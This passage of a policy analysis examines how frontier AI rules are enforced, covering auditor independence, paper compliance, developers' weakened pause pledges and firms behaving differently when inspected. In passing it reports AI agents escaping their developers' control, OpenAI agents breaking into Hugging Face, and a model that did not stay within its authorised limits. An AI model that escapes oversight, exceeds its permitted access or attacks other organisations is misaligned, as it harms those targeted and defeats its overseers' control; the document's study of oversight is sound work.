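California divides the work among several offices. The Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, receives incident reports under SB 53, and the Attorney General can ask a court for fines. The Government Operations Agency will register AI auditors. The number of staff working on frontier AI is much less clear in these offices than in Brussels.

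The state has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it regulates. Of the contributors to Ziosi's report on California's law, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI. Three people are too few to show a pattern in the labour market, but a frontier developer can usually pay far more than a state government.

California has been able to seek fines since January 2026. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that several American states, which she didn't name, were investigating the summer's incidents. An investigation may stay confidential for months, so an attorney general who has announced nothing may still be investigating.

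New York put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department therefore has experience with firms whose business changes from day to day, though its bank examiners would need new skills to judge an AI developer's safety tests. Large developers will cover the office's costs. This may make the office sympathetic to the industry, but a single developer can't withhold its share or choose another regulator after a critical finding. The Attorney General's new AI unit can't seek penalties under the RAISE Act until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

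Illinois also leaves enforcement to its Attorney General. Its main source of technical evidence will be yearly examinations by private auditors, required from January 2028. Until then, the state will depend on what developers report and what its own lawyers can find out.

The federal government has technical expertise but less power over safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, tests models by agreement with their developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security has armed agents and can seek large penalties, but its powers concern exports. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies and act against deceptive statements, which could include false claims about safety. Congress has not given any of these agencies a general duty to inspect frontier models.

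### What New York City's enforcement missed

Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, has been in force long enough for an outside body to examine how a regulator used its powers. The law applies to employers, so it offers only indirect evidence about frontier AI. But it required audits of a technology that the agency in charge had little experience with, a problem that state regulators will also face.

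The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144* in December 2025. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

If all 17 were real violations and the department's one case was among them, the department had found about 6% of the violations, so d in the deterrence condition, the chance that an inspection finds a violation, was about 0.06. The true figure may be higher, because the Comptroller called the cases potential violations and did not prove each one. Even so, the Comptroller's officials found many more problems than the department's officials did with access to the same companies.

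The department also relied heavily on complaints to decide where to look. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and found that operators often sent callers with complaints about hiring tools to the wrong place. The department received few complaints, but this was weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

Complaints are a poor guide to whether companies follow this kind of rule. A job applicant may never learn that an employer used a program to reject them, and the public can't tell whether a frontier developer skipped a test. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a separate online channel that the AI Office has for companies that build products on general-purpose models. Those companies work with the models every day and are better placed than a job applicant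 to notice a missing document, but they too see only the finished model.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they check

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, in western India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state pollution board.

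The researchers worked with the board for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff also returned to some of the plants, without warning the auditor, and measured the same emissions again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

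Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that they did not measure honestly.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The improvement also appeared among auditors who worked in both groups, so it did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

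A version of the deterrence condition explains why the old system failed. Let V be the future profit that an auditor expects from a client, and h the extra chance of losing that client after an honest but unfavourable report. Let r be the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and K what exposure would cost the auditor. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly when

r × K ≥ h × V

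Suppose a frontier developer is worth $3 million in future profit to its auditor, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If exposure of a misleading report would cost it $10 million in lost business, the auditor needs to face at least a 15% chance of exposure to report honestly. Random assignment brings the added risk of losing the contract close to zero, because the developer can no longer choose its auditor. Repeat measurements raise the chance that a misleading report is exposed.

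The condition suggests that AI auditors will be under more pressure than most auditors. Only a few companies train models above the American compute threshold and earn more than $500 million a year, so losing one as a client could cost a specialised auditor much of its income. But an auditor with so few clients is easy to watch, and a public scandal might put it out of business.

The Gujarat experiment is an imperfect guide to AI audits. The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the repeat measurements together, so their main result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Their staff could put a probe into a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI auditor has to judge whether a developer followed a framework that the developer wrote itself. Two honest auditors might disagree about that, so a second opinion would expose careless or false work less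 reliably than a second measurement did in Gujarat.

The plants cut pollution partly because the board could punish them. An honest audit would have less effect on an AI developer's behavior if the state had no realistic plan for acting on a bad result.

### Doubling the number of inspections

Like better audits, more frequent government inspections are a way to improve compliance. Duflo and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), again with Gujarat's pollution board. They doubled the inspection rate for a random half of 960 plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random.

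Compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections found fewer extreme violations than the visits the board's officials planned themselves. The board reserved its heavy penalties mostly for extreme cases, so a plant slightly above the limit was unlikely to be penalized heavily after another visit.

Before the experiment, the board had concentrated its inspections on the plants it suspected of polluting the most. Duflo and colleagues estimated that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their model, inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This result comes partly from simulation, and it depends on the regulator being reasonably honest and having useful local knowledge.

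The two studies are compatible. The first assigned auditors to plants at random, which removed the plants' influence over the auditors. The second chose plants for extra inspections at random, which prevented officials from using what they knew. A regulator could therefore appoint auditors at random and still choose what the auditors examine.

Frontier AI has so few developers that a state could inspect all of them, so the main choice is what to examine at each one. Illinois gives every large developer one audit a year, whether it has released one minor update or three major models. An agency with technical staff could add visits after a major release or an accident. An agency without such staff would have little basis for deciding when to visit, so its extra inspections would have even less effect than those in Gujarat.

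### American rules for AI auditors

All three American arrangements resemble Gujarat's old system in at least one important way.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, experiment | Chance | A central pool | Independent staff, at a random sample of plants |
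| Illinois | The developer | The developer, but never according to the result | Nobody routinely; the developer publishes a redacted report |
| California | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | A state agency, when it investigates a suspected violation |
| White House Accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Nobody with legal authority |

Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, so a developer can't offer an auditor a bonus for a favourable report, but it can still hire a different auditor the following year. In the condition above, the ban removes an immediate reward for leniency but not h × V, the expected loss from honesty.

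California's rules on independence are more detailed. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, or evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who was materially responsible for the audit's subject at the developer within the past 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could check an old audit after an accident.

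Most of these rules concern an auditor's past and present ties to a developer, but the problem in Gujarat was that the auditors wanted the plant to hire them again. A court might treat the hope of another contract as an interest that impairs objectivity, but the state can hardly ban every auditor who has that hope, because almost all private auditors do.

Auditors that seek California's voluntary credential face more scrutiny. They must show the state that they have expertise in AI risks and report every year on their methods and any funding that bears on their independence. The state can suspend or end the credential. That threat raises K, the loss from exposure, but it deters bad audits only if somebody reviews enough audits to find them. The state has yet to open its register of auditors, and Mondaq gives two different deadlines for doing so, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

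The White House Accord offers the least protection. It is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its external auditor's findings could probably replace the auditor or leave the Accord. The six signatories might still choose a respected auditor to reassure customers and investors. Such an auditor has more to lose from a false report, and this is the main safeguard when no regulator checks the work.

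A state could adopt parts of Gujarat's approach to auditing without creating a large inspectorate. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the state would appoint an auditor and pay it from the fund. New York and Illinois already plan to charge developers for their regulators' costs, so making developers pay for oversight would not be new. Gujarat's random assignment would be harder to copy with only a few qualified auditors, some of whom might already work for the developer. The state could instead choose the auditor itself, replace it every few years and ask a second team to repeat part of each examination.

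### Private auditors or public inspectors

Private auditors are more skilled than regulators. A specialist organisation can test models from several developers, pay more than a government and hire people who would never join a civil service. It can also start quickly. METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring systems found new vulnerabilities in three weeks, while the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its first letters eleven weeks after sending them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because METR had OpenAI's consent and didn't have to build a case that would hold up in court.

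But private specialists can make dangerous mistakes too. In the Anthropic incidents, a configuration error at the company's testing partner, Irregular, gave a model access to the real internet instead of only a simulated network, KultureGeek reports. Virkkunen has also listed independent evaluators among the organisations whose agents escaped control, according to Punto Informatico. A regulator that hires such firms needs enough in-house expertise to judge their work.

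Public inspectors have legal powers that no private firm can get by contract. The Commission can demand a model's weights even if the developer objects, while METR would have to leave if Anthropic withdrew its invitation. Inspectors who stay in government also don't depend on a developer for their next job, but one who expects to move to OpenAI in two years may hesitate to recommend a record fine against it.

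Public bodies can also lack independence or competence. Former officials have accused political appointees at the US Commerce Department of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling, and the New York City department missed most of the potential violations that the Comptroller found. Moving work from private auditors to the government would not by itself solve either problem. Agencies would also need protection from political pressure to act independently, and better staff and methods to find violations.

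Under the EU's rules for model evaluations, the European Commission can appoint private experts and use its own legal powers to give them access to a model. When it judges an expert's independence, its implementing regulation requires it to consider any contract the expert had with the model's developer or another developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but can't choose a replacement.

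This arrangement keeps the developer from choosing its examiner, but the pool of candidates is small. METR works inside Anthropic, and Apollo works inside OpenAI. The regulation only requires the Commission to consider such ties, so it could still appoint either group to examine a different developer. If the Commission weighed these ties strictly, it would exclude some of the people best able to find a hidden problem. With a looser approach, the developer or anyone who thought the findings too lenient could challenge the expert's independence.

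## Compliance in substance and compliance on paper

A developer can satisfy an inspector by making the changes in conduct that a rule was meant to bring about, or by producing the required documents without making those changes. The second is called *paper compliance*, and it is hard to recognise from outside because a careful developer and a careless one can publish the same safety framework.

Four signs help distinguish compliance in substance from compliance on paper. The clearest is that a firm changes a decision because of a rule, such as by delaying a release, withholding a model or no longer using a tool, although a firm that was already careful may have nothing to change. The second is cost, since a firm that only wants to look compliant will rarely give up revenue unless the publicity is worth more. The third is that someone independent of the firm can check its claim, as METR did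 when it read passages that Anthropic had cut from a public risk report. The fourth is that the firm's practice matches its documents. This is the easiest to fake, because a firm can write promises too vague to break, or weaken a promise shortly before breaking it.

### What New York employers published

The most detailed evidence on paper compliance with an AI law is about employers, not developers. It comes from outside researchers who studied the bias audits that employers published under New York City's Local Law 144.

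In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers that were hiring in New York at the time had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

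A missing audit report doesn't prove a violation. The employer may not use an automated tool, may use one without knowing about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. It may also have sent candidates the notice by email or post, or put the documents where hardly anyone can find them. Some of this conduct is lawful and some isn't, but an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Researchers can count the employers that show they comply, but they can't calculate the share that break the law, because they don't know how many employers it covers.

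The law largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said that, to comply, it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. That employer had changed its conduct, but a student searching its website would have found no report, just as at an employer that ignored the law.

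The published results also look suspiciously good. A bias audit compares how often a tool favours different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors told the researchers that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

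Those clients may have made a sensible calculation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the law at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate win a discrimination case worth much more. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it, though it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool. The researchers stress that their data are consistent with employers hiding bad results but can't prove it.

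### What auditors saw

The auditors' comments come from *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), which is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools it covers. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but doubted that it worked.

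Many employers couldn't give their auditors the necessary data, because the vendors that built the tools had it. The law places no duty on vendors, and some vendors refused to share the data or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor said the official guidance barely covered how to choose the data, so anyone acting in bad faith could pick records that "would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Some employers treated another of their own departments as the independent auditor.

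The interviews also contain evidence of real change. Some clients supplied little data at first but gave full access after the early results showed a problem. Others wrote down for the first time how their hiring systems worked, or asked for help with wider policies on AI. These accounts show that an audit can change a firm's practice, but not how often it does, because they come from people who sell audit services and several auditors with published reports declined to take part.

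### What the audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines every report the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report, although an industry survey found that more than 98% use applicant-tracking software. Such software doesn't always fall under the law, so the gap is another example of null compliance.

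Three quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, 16% used test data, and the rest didn't make clear which kind they used. In at least one case, the auditor created test data by having a computer generate random scores for imaginary applicants. Even real data may come from other companies, because the city lets employers that use the same tool pool their records. Reports posted by JetBlue and Pfizer, among others, seem to share some underlying results. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

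The audits covered race and sex, as the law requires, and almost none covered other characteristics, such as age or disability. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose that date. In 62%, they couldn't identify the job.

A more serious gap is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex and all of them were women, the tool advanced between 40 and 90 of 150 women, or 27% to 60%. The true ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the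 applicants with missing data are unlikely to belong to a single group. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

More than half of the audits (53%) reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers published unfavourable results. This is consistent with the earlier finding of nine in 386, because one audit contains many ratios and the later sample was larger.

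Employers must renew the audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups used data from the same period as the first report. Employers often posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed.

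An employer could follow Local Law 144 exactly and still use a biased tool, because the law requires employers to publish bias audit results but not to act on them.

### Signatures and safety frameworks

Frontier developers have less room than employers to argue that a law doesn't cover them, since coverage depends on measurable quantities such as compute and revenue, but they write their own frameworks and so have more choice over what they promise.

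A provider can demonstrate compliance with parts of the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, and signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral agreed to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

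These decisions were a poor guide to published safety practices. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Mistral last of nine companies and urged it to publish a full safety framework, while Meta came fourth. Mistral may have given the AI Office documents that the public can't see. But signing takes little effort, and a provider that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act.

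Regulation seems to have changed what developers write. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Without that statement, an auditor can check that a meeting took place but not that anyone there had the authority to stop the release.

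xAI has also challenged a disclosure law openly. In December 2025, it sued to block a Californian law that requires developers to reveal information about their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that the law would destroy its trade secrets. A lawsuit at least tells the state that the company objects, whereas a vague filing might go unnoticed.

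### Two disputes over OpenAI's conduct

The first public allegation that a developer had breached SB 53 came in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

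OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model couldn't. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

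OpenAI's reading of its own rule may be correct, and because OpenAI published it with the model, others could criticize it immediately. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can override that group. In effect, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

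California sued OpenAI nine months later, on 16 November 2026, over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping, despite having assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight. If the state proves this, it will be the clearest known case of a frontier developer whose practice didn't match its statements.

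Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. His office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. It also said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

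The state's case rests on public nuisance and its Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News, which doesn't list SB 53 as a ground. If the state wins on those grounds, a developer could be liable for dangerous testing even if it had fully followed its own framework. An undemanding framework would then offer much less protection.

### Scoring the promises

Researchers have also systematically compared companies' promises and practices. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023, on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from the companies' own public documents. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research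 group SaferAI, assessed the strength of the companies' safety frameworks using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded evidence from public sources and a company survey.

| Scoring | What it covers | Method | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' White House commitments | 30 yes-or-no indicators; evidence to the end of 2024 | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI); mean 53% |
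| Stelling and colleagues | 12 companies' safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic); median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies' safety practices | 37 indicators; evidence to 3 June 2026 | F (Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI) to C+ (Anthropic) |

Anthropic comes first or second in all three scorings, but its scores range from 34% to 80%, mainly because they measure different things. The White House commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Most companies scored 100% on the promise to label AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they didn't make models that produce either.

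A zero in that study, like a missing report in New York, does not establish noncompliance, since a company may have kept its promise without publishing the evidence. This matters most for the security of model weights, where publishing every detail could help thieves. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores imply 17%. The two scorers initially agreed on about 76% of their answers and settled the rest in discussion with the other authors.

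The framework scores are low partly because the standard is demanding and AI risk management is young. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. But that is three times the median, so most companies could do much better by copying their competitors. In many frameworks, the company says that it "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which is a promise it can hardly break. Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored documents, so a company might do more or less than it has written down.

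Of the three projects, the *AI Safety Index* comes closest to assessing conduct, because it includes incidents, test results and political activity as well as documents, but it also depends most on the graders' opinions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could do badly on those two indicators and still test its models well. None of the three projects could check inside a company whether staff followed the procedures.

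### After the federal duty ended

The reports that Biden's executive order required were confidential, so outsiders can't compare what companies disclosed before and after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, or tell whether any company kept sending similar information voluntarily.

Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments formally remained in place after the revocation, but their evidence ends 20 days before it. Later sources show that some related practices continued. OpenAI let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and twelve companies had published safety frameworks by that December. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still praised OpenAI's external testing and Anthropic's publication of the instructions that guide its models.

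Developers had other reasons for these practices. Customers want information about a model's abilities, and duties in Europe and California took effect within a year of the revocation. The evidence therefore doesn't show what developers would do if every such duty disappeared.

Promises to pause fared worse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Revoking the order can't have directly caused these changes, because the order required reports but never a pause.

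Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its pledge had been unusually firm. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The stated concern was that a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals.

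That argument has some force if the rivals are less careful, because a pause by one company delays its own models but does little to delay dangerous ones elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore the pledge.

SB 53 allows such changes, but a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. The law may encourage weaker promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking its framework but not for writing a modest one. Anthropic's practice may match its document better since the change simply because the document promises less. But Anthropic made the change openly, so outsiders know not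 to rely on the old pledge.

### Pauses, withheld models and support for regulation

The same companies also made real sacrifices in 2026. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, through a programme for defending computer systems that it expanded in June, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. No American or European law required Anthropic to withhold it from the public. By contrast, the federal government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's next models in June.

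OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face attack, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused more training in September after further incidents. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations.

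In these cases developers changed their decisions, which was probably expensive, because delaying a model loses sales and gives competitors time to catch up. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but they have to rely on what the company or its staff say about a training pause.

Developers have also asked for binding rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic said it would prefer federal regulation but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. Anthropic probably gave up little by endorsing the bill, because it already published a safety framework and the law let it choose the contents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the law's requirements as a low floor.

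OpenAI's position changed more. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's own agents had done something very similar a month before the proposal. Since OpenAI had already promised to improve its controls, the amendment would mostly have added costs for companies that hadn't.

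Support for a general pause is much more conditional. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of slowing or stopping frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' proposals would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. So far, the endorsements have not committed any company to act, and the proposals leave open what would trigger a pause and who would decide when it ended.

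### Why developers do more than the law requires

*Liability* explains OpenAI's pauses fairly well. Its agents had attacked another company, and continuing unchanged would have made a later lawsuit harder to defend against. Even a company that didn't care about catastrophes might have paused for that reason. But fear of lawsuits probably also led some New York employers to keep their audits private, and it could explain why OpenAI hasn't answered California's questions, if the state's account is correct.

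*Reputation* fits the timing of OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53. An expert quoted by Fortune suggested that, after the attack, the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it supports safe development. The expert also thought OpenAI might want both to prevent a catastrophe and to hinder its competitors.

*Advantage over rivals* explains that request less well than it first appears to, because SB 53 exempts smaller competitors from most of its duties, and large ones such as Google can afford to comply. Competition better explains the weakened pause pledges, since several companies made their new terms depend on what competitors do.

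The best evidence of sincere concern is restraint that a company showed before an accident or an investigation. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the July incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, it had also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Both decisions cost money, but they also brought favourable publicity, and selling a powerful security tool to selected organisations can be profitable.

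Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge and restricted Mythos Preview in the same year. Its leaders could have made both choices because they sincerely feared AI and believed the world was safer with their company in the lead, or because they wanted the company to grow and to avoid blame for a disaster. The motive would matter more once public attention moved elsewhere, because a developer that had paused mainly over lawsuits and bad press would then have less reason to pause again than one that feared its own models.

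## Changing behaviour around inspections

A developer can also follow a rule in full, but only while somebody is checking. Suppose that monitoring its internal AI agents costs a developer $10,000 a day, and that the fine for being caught by an inspector with the monitoring off is $1 million. If the inspector comes on four random days a year, each day without monitoring carries an expected fine of about $11,000, so leaving the monitoring on is cheaper. If the developer knows the four dates, it can run the monitoring only on those days and save $3.6 million a year without the inspector ever finding a violation.

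Changing behaviour around inspections only works if the firm can do it quickly, cheaply and without leaving a trace. A developer could postpone a risky experiment until the auditor has left, but it couldn't build a secure data centre for the visit and take it down afterwards. Records also make switching harder, because an auditor who asks for a year of monitoring logs will see any gaps unless the developer has falsified the logs.

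To tell whether a firm behaves differently between visits, an inspector needs information about those days from a source the firm doesn't control. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, points out that such information is rarely available, and that inspected and uninspected days are hard to compare because inspectors often come after something has already gone wrong. Researchers have overcome these problems in a few industries outside AI, using satellites, undercover shoppers and instruments fitted to cars.

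### Air pollution every sixth day

The EPA, the US environmental agency, sets limits for fine particles in outdoor air and penalises counties that exceed them. Many monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day to save money. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it samples daily. The agency publishes the sampling dates before each year begins.

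Zou used satellite images to estimate daily particle levels near 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most likely cause. Zou also found no difference near sites that sampled every day. When a six-day site closed, the difference near it disappeared, even though the EPA's calendar continued.

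The difference was much larger than average in places that were close to a violation. It exceeded 7% in counties where particle readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero in places with clean air. If developers behave similarly, auditors should expect the largest changes around inspections at firms that would otherwise fail.

Local governments seem to have been involved. They can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to do so on monitored days, which amounts to about 100 extra warnings among the 6,232 Zou examined. He couldn't observe whether officials also asked factories to cut production. But large differences in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, which typically use only about 60% of their capacity and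 can shift work to another day. Shifting work would be expensive for coal power plants, which run around the clock.

The satellite measured the air only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., over squares ten kilometres wide, so Zou's results describe areas rather than individual polluters. They do suggest that more frequent sampling could help. Around sites that sampled every third day, the difference was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found a response at some of these sites that were far from any daily monitor.

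A public body that runs its own monitors can also stop measuring at convenient times. Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for strategic shutdowns among more than 1,300 American monitors and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas (*What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, 2021). Frontier developers likewise run most of the systems that record what their models do.

### Illegal fish sales in Chile

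Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fish service to test ways of enforcing the ban in 2015. They studied 106 groups of vendors, each of which moves between open-air markets on set days of the week. They randomly decided which groups would get inspections, how often, and whether on a predictable schedule. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

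To find out what vendors did when no inspector was present, the researchers sent "mystery shoppers" to pose as customers and try to buy hake, making about 900 visits during the month. Predictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 6.0 percentage points compared with uninspected markets, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Unpredictable inspections reduced it by 19.2 points. If predictability made no difference, a gap that large between the two schedules would occur less than 4% of the time.

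Vendors inspected on a predictable schedule could sell at the markets inspectors didn't visit. The same vendor was more likely to offer hake at a market, or on a weekday, that had no previous inspections. This part of the evidence is weaker because the fish service, not the researchers, chose which of a group's markets to inspect.

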